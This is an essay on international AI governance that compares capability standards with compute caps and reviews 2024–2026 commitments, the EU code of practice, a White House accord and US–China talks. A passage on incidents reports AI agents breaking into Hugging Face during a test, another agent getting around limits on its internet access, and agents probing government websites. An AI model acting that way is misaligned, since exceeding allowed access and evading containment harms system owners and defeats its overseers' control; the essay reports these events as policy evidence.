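States could regulate what a model can do instead of limiting training compute. A capability standard sets duties or limits that apply when tests show that a model can do a specified task, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. Better training methods don't weaken such a standard the way they weaken a compute cap, because it covers any model with the ability, however little compute was used to train it.

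### How a capability standard works

A capability standard consists of a test, a level on that test and a consequence for reaching the level. Suppose states agree on 50 hacking tasks and require any developer whose model completes 25 of them to give access only to vetted customers. The level of 25 tasks is then a trigger threshold. It would be a cap if states banned models above that level.

Negotiators could weaken this standard without changing the figure of 25. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each task in one attempt. If testers allow one attempt per task, it will complete about 5 of the 50. If they allow ten, and the attempts are independent, it will complete about 33, because its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A real attacker can try many times, so a one-attempt test understates the danger. A reluctant government might find it easier to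 bargain over the number of attempts than over the figure of 25, because the number of attempts looks like a technical detail.

Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. The standard therefore needs a default for unclear results. It could apply duties only once testers have proved a capability, which favours the developer, or apply them until testers have ruled the capability out, which is more cautious.

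### What exists at the end of 2026

The closest thing to an international capability standard is a set of promises by companies. In May 2024, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies choose their own thresholds, and no authority can enforce the promises.

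Governments at the same summit committed to less. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. The nations do not appear to have agreed on any since.

In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains that a developer whose model poses systemic risk must be able to show why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months. The European Commission says its AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

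President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. In the one-page accord, the companies promise internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and set standards themselves.

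The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical apart from the American term. Neither statement sets any limits. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of their content or timetable. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

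| Text | International? | Binding? | Review by a set date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Yes | No | No |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Within the EU | No, but the AI Act is | At least every two years |
| White House accord (2026) | No | No | No |
| US–China dialogue (2026) | Yes | Sets no limits | Further talks only |

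None of these is a negotiated standard in the way the aircraft and ship rules are. But they can show how governments and companies behave when writing rules about capabilities, which is some evidence about each of the five premises.

### Who softened the first texts

The first premise is that the opening level is a compromise, low enough for reluctant states to accept. The companies at Seoul avoided a compromise by not setting a common level. In the example of states A, B and C, this would be like each state applying the level it prefers (2, 5 and 9) instead of all three applying 4. Careful companies can then be as strict as they like. But if one accident is enough to cause a disaster, the lowest level matters most, and here it is 2, below the 4 that the states would have negotiated.

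The EU code shows more direct signs of softening. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders helped draft it, and it was finished in July 2025, two months late, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs left performance indicators out of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead, which let a regulator see what a company did but don't provide a number to hold it to. This may have been a concession to developers, but the chairs may also have decided that nobody yet knew which numbers to use.

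The White House accord is weak because it reflects what Trump's own government wanted. No foreign state had to agree to it, so the law of the least ambitious programme can't explain its modest content. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that in June he ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine advanced models before release. In September he endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing".

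That makes a low first level in an international agreement more likely, since the United States would be the hardest state to do without. Majority voting would also help less than in the three-state example, because if the other states outvoted the United States, most leading developers would be outside the agreement.

### A postponement six days before the deadline

The EU's treatment of high-risk AI systems is the best available evidence for the second premise, that weak levels persist because reviews come late or fail. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when companies would have to meet most of the duties for these systems. This was a dated stage that would have taken effect if nobody had acted. But the EU amended the law to move the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law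 Review, 2026).

The default did not protect the stage, because those who wanted a delay had the votes to change the default. The clause on sulphur in ships' fuel limited both the grounds for a delay and its length. The AI Act put no such limits on its legislators. A treaty can impose them on its parties, but a legislature can't easily impose them on itself.

The European Commission made its proposal partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. Similar delays are likely elsewhere. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the work of ISO and the IEC, two private bodies in which national delegations write voluntary technical standards by consensus. The two bodies typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can start earlier.

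The evidence against the premise is that the EU's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, as did the Commission's power to fine developers in August 2026. These duties are closer to a capability standard than the postponed ones, which depend on what a system is for. The code's first two-year review is not due until the summer of 2027, so it is too early to say whether the AI Office will be late, or whether a review on time will change anything.

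The Seoul commitments are weaker evidence that standards get stuck. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists only one update since publication, in February 2025, when more organisations signed. But the commitments did not require a joint review, so the lack of one breaks no promise. There was a clearer failure to follow up on the thresholds that 27 nations promised to develop.

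### Tests that expire

The third premise, that technology moves away from the agreed level, works differently for capabilities. A fixed limit on aircraft has less effect as aircraft improve, because more of them beat it. But if a standard places duties on AI models that reach a fixed capability level, it covers more models as they improve, without any new agreement. Such a standard could look weak in its first year because no model has reached the level, and be demanding three years later.

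Tests of AI capabilities go out of date. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch said the test could no longer separate the leading models.

The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems in June 2026 and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. It had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But a score of 5% on the original set is two or three correct answers, and three out of 43 would still be only 7%. The corrections can therefore explain only a small part of the rise, unless the errors caused many correct answers to be marked wrong in 2025. Tests of hacking or biology, where AI capabilities are more dangerous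 than in mathematics, could become too easy just as fast.

When a model reaches the highest level a test can measure, the result can still trigger duties set at that level, but the test can't show when stricter duties set at a higher level should apply. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. If a treaty set some duties for models that reach 16 hours and stricter ones for models that reach 160, testers could identify models that had reached the first threshold but couldn't reliably tell when a model reached the second.

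If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings). Testers would have that long to build and check the new test. ICAO's committee works on a three-year cycle, so it would not have met again by then. Until the new test is ready, how strict the standard is will depend on how it treats unclear results. If the stricter duties apply only to models that have been shown to reach 160 hours, they will not apply to any model during that time.

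Errors cause a similar problem. Epoch could correct its test problems at any time, but if a test were part of a treaty's annex, states might have to amend the treaty to fix it, and amendments are slow even under the IMO's tacit acceptance procedure. Negotiators could avoid this by describing the capability in the treaty and leaving the choice of test to a technical body. States would then argue over who sits on that body, because its members would effectively decide how strict the standard is.

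### Do companies and states have a stake in the present level?

The fourth premise, that products built under a weak requirement stay in use, applies equally to a capability standard and a compute cap, because the models already in use are the same. Developers can change hosted models within months, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

The fifth premise is that a standard's existing level makes it harder to tighten. Companies have so far spent little to meet the international texts, so they have few investments to defend. The White House accord may even give companies some interest in stricter rules, since a company that already pays for an auditor loses little if the law requires its competitors to hire one too. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI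 Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord could also help companies and the government resist a law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed it as a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. If the public agrees, legislators will feel less pressure to act. The aircraft standard may have caused the same kind of political lock-in, and the effect is just as hard to observe here. The accord has not ended the pressure, since two months after the signing the member of Congress Yassamin Ansari was still demanding an urgent pause in advanced development.

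States have a strong interest in staying ahead that doesn't come from any existing standard. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States would probably oppose a strict limit on its own models for this reason even if the Seoul commitments and the accord had never existed. There is plenty of evidence so far that strict rules are hard to agree on, but almost none that weak rules have made agreement harder.

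### Standards that companies can loosen

Aircraft and ship standards rarely get weaker, because no state can lower an agreed level on its own. A voluntary standard lacks this protection, because each company can change its own policy whenever it wants.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change seems hard to reconcile with what Anthropic and the other companies promised in Seoul, although each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

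So getting stuck may be the better outcome for voluntary standards. Like the aircraft CO2 limits, a weak but binding capability standard could at least prevent backsliding by keeping companies from abandoning precautions they already take.

A company that pauses alone may fall behind, so Anthropic has good reason to make its promise to pause depend on what competitors do. A binding standard would remove that reason if it covered every competitor. If it covered only American companies, they could make the same argument about Chinese ones.

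### Changes forced by incidents

Companies have also become stricter much faster than any review clause would have required. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. About five weeks later, by 18 August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in part of its training and was preparing to change its safety rules, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September another agent got around limits on its internet access, and by 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported this sequence, while the Associated Press linked the second pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

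Accidents speed up shipping rules too, though IMO took more than a year to revise its timetable for single-hull tankers after each of two major spills. OpenAI reacted within weeks the first time and within days the second. But IMO's new timetable bound shipowners worldwide, whereas OpenAI's pauses bound only OpenAI. The company also decides when to resume training, since it said it would do so once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

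Broader agreements did reflect some of what happened. In the White House accord, signed days after the second pause, companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The US–China incident channel also addresses the problem the break-ins exposed. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

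Neither text turned the pauses into a standard. The accord contains no test that would require a company to stop training and no conditions for resuming. A company could react more slowly than OpenAI did without violating the accord.

The incident channel may need a negotiated level sooner. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other country. He expects unauthorised access by an AI agent to be one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, many break-ins without such harm would go unreported. This would be a small example of the first premise, since a government that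 wants to hide its companies' failures will prefer the higher threshold.

### An ICAO for AI

Some researchers have proposed building AI standards on the aviation and shipping model. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out the most detailed version in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies or models. To be certified, a state would have to regulate its AI developers according to international minimum standards. The proposal leaves out military AI.

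Trager and colleagues propose enforcing the standards through market access. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export AI chips to those states. The proposal borrows from ICAO and IMO, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could eventually require a state to put these bans into its own law. A state that stopped enforcing the rules would then risk losing its own market access, so states could avoid enforcement only by acting together.

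In the three-state example, the threat of trade restrictions made state A accept a higher level. A similar threat could work on most countries, because they depend on others for chips and advanced models. It would work less well on the United States, which supplies much of both. Enforcement at the border would also be harder than in aviation. Inspectors can check an airliner's certificate, but they can't tell from a product whether its designers used a model from an uncertified state.

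Trager and colleagues expect that if inspection were left to national regulators, governments could keep their companies' secrets from foreign inspectors and react quickly to violations, and poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The weakness is that each state would have to trust other governments' accounts of what their most valuable companies' models can do.

The proposal also calls for states to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a summit and to develop the standards separately. That could speed up agreement, but it postpones the question of how strict the standards should be, which the least ambitious states care about most. Until the members agreed on minimum standards, the new organisation would have nothing to certify. If it then decided by consensus, as ICAO and IMO usually do, its standards would be as hard to tighten as theirs.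 The proposal copies how those agencies get manufacturers to comply, which works well, but it would need different rules for revising the standards.

Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group that could expand later. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three possible groups. The 11 signatories of the Seoul Declaration, which include the United States, the EU and Japan, could respond quickly and seem best suited to setting safety thresholds for advanced models. A group with both the United States and China would be slower but would suit standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. A group open to all countries would be the most legitimate but the slowest to respond.

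The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel fits the second of these suggestions. The first has become less realistic since 2024, because it depends on the United States wanting to set common thresholds with its allies.

### Why sceptics expect no agreement soon

Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that preventive agreements on AI are nearly impossible. The United States could regulate its own companies, so it needs little from other countries. Checking compliance would mean giving outsiders some access to models and training methods that governments increasingly treat as strategic secrets. Earlier standards for civilian technology didn't raise this problem, and he therefore sees AI agreements as closer to disarmament agreements.

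Leicht also argues that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is and why it matters, so a compromise that officials reach on consumer protection may collapse when their leaders start to see AI as a security question. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation and almost failed once AI became politically important. If this happened to a negotiated standard, states wouldn't reach even a weak first level. The shipping talks on the Net-Zero Framework show the same danger, even though the technology didn't change.

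He expects international action to come in reaction to crises and to deal with one narrow problem at a time. The events of 2026 partly support this view. The United States and China began to cooperate after serious incidents, on a reporting channel rather than on limits. Chan told The Straits Times (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*) that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

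Trump's announcement of joint guardrails two months later suggests McGuire's limit can change, though the evidence is weak because the announcement had no content. Bessent had also said before the November meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they agreed on tests, they would have the measure for a capability standard before setting its level, which is how ICAO's committee began its work on aircraft CO2.

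Leicht recommends preparing short, separate proposals that leaders can adopt during a crisis. Leaders are unlikely to negotiate a good review clause in the middle of a crisis, so the draft would already have to contain one. The draft could include a second stage with a set date, limited grounds for delaying it, and a rule for what happens when the test no longer works.
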